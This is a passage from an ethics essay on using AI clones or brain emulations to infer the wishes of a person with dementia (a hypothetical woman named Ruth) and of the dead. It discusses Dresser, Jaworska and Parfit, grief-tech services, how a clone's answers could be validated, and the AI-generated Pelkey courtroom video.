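In Dresser's view, a clone made before the illness is a poor guide to the woman who has it. A nurse who sees Ruth at breakfast knows more about her present pleasures and fears. The clone could still help explain details, such as why a particular song upsets her. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using preference predictors in decisions about patients' best interests too. Earp and colleagues accept that an incapacitated patient's current wishes may deserve consideration in their own right, as well as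 offering clues to her earlier ones.

On Jaworska's view, Ruth's carers should ask why she plays the hymns. If she thinks the music helps the other residents, and would feel she had let them down by stopping, she values something that may have meant little to her at 60. The copy wouldn't know this unless someone told it. It might then help her with her present plans, instead of enforcing her former ones, by suggesting other pieces she knows by heart or explaining how she used to practise when her hands hurt.

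A clone's inference is not a good enough reason to withhold antibiotics from a woman who enjoys her life. If the inference is wrong, she loses the rest of a life she likes. The case is much harder if Ruth clearly and repeatedly refused treatment over several years, because doctors who treated her would be overruling Ruth herself.

A brain emulation of Ruth made at 60 might understand better than anyone else how much she had dreaded dementia. By Parfit's standard, it could also be more closely connected to Ruth at 60 than the patient is. But it would never have had dementia, and like many healthy people, it might be wrong about what living with dementia is like. Dresser has used Parfit's ideas to ask whether a patient who has lost most of her connections to her earlier self should be bound by that earlier self's wishes. If the connections are too weak for Ruth at 60 to decide whether the patient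 lives, the emulation can't gain that authority by being more like Ruth at 60.

### Three questions about the views of the dead

After Ruth's death, her views can no longer change, so a frozen clone doesn't become less faithful to what she believed at the end. But the world keeps changing, and people will ask the clone about things she never heard of.

Several companies already sell simulated conversations with the dead. Annoni and colleagues list HereAfter AI, StoryFile and You, Only Virtual, which combine conversational AI with archives of recordings and other material. Another, Eternos, promises that a customer's "essence lives on in perpetuity". An archive can preserve what someone said for as long as the files last, but the software, like any AI clone, has to infer what they would have said beyond that.

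Suppose Ruth dies at 70 and leaves her brother in charge of a fund for the hospice that nursed her mother. Five years later, the hospice replaces some of its night nurses with robots that talk to patients. Her brother wonders whether she would want the gifts to continue, and he could ask her copy.

| Question | What the answer rests on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What did she say? | Her own dated words | Read or listen to the record |
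| What would she have said then? | Her views when she died, applied to a description of the robots | Before she dies, test the clone on answers its builder has kept from it |
| What would she think by now? | A guess about how five more years would have changed her | Impossible for Ruth, though tests on living people can show how often such guesses are right |

Ruth's records may contain a remark, made when she was 63, that nobody should have to lie awake alone in a hospice. That answers the first question, and the clone should quote it with its date. Her brother still can't learn from it whether a robot counts as company. If Ruth never mentioned the subject, the clone should say so.

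To find out what Ruth would have said then, someone has to tell the clone about the robots, and the description may influence the answer. The clone may react differently to "machines instead of nurses" than to "company for patients all night". Her brother should try both descriptions, and if the answers differ, he has learned little about Ruth. The clone may also use ideas she never encountered. A clone of someone who died in 2010 may run on a model trained on arguments from the next fifteen years.

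It is even harder to say what she would think by now. If Ruth had lived, she might have been a patient at the hospice and grown fond of a robot, or she might have spent a frightening night pressing a call button that only a robot answered. She would have had different reasons in each case, and we can't tell from her records which life she would have had. There may be no single fact about what she would think.

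Kiley and Vaisey found little lasting change in living people's views on most questions, so on a familiar subject the original's last known view is often a good guess at what they would think now. It is a worse guess on subjects such as gay rights, where many individuals changed their minds. Suppose a man died in 2005 opposed to same-sex marriage, and 40% of living people who resembled him and shared his opposition have since dropped it. The best single guess is that he would still be opposed, but that guess would be wrong for four such men in ten. It is more honest for the copy to give his old opinion with its date, and to say how many people like him have changed theirs, than to choose a current opinion for him.

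Builders could measure how well clones answer such questions by freezing clones of living volunteers today. Ten years later, they could tell the clones what had happened since and compare the clones' answers with the volunteers'. The results would give an error rate for the clones of people who died in the meantime. That rate might be too low, because those people could have been older or sicker than the volunteers who survived.

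A clone that develops can discuss the robots without a special briefing, but it will also form opinions that Ruth never held. After enough updates, her family may no longer be able to tell which of its remarks come from her. A frozen clone stays faithful to Ruth, but it may condemn the robots because the ones she had seen were useless, even though current ones are not. Keeping the frozen version and labelling everything the developing one adds would let her family see which opinions were hers.

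People already use AI to speak for the dead. In May 2025, an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in 2021. In the video, Pelkey's likeness addressed his killer and spoke of forgiveness. His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script, trying to express what he would have said. She knew him well, so she may have been right, but the words were hers, and his face and voice could make them seem like his own testimony. A written statement that began "I think my brother would have forgiven you" would have made the same point without that risk.

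Ruth's brother can be equally plain with the hospice. If the clone's answer persuades him to end the gifts, he should explain his reasons in a letter and sign it with his own name.
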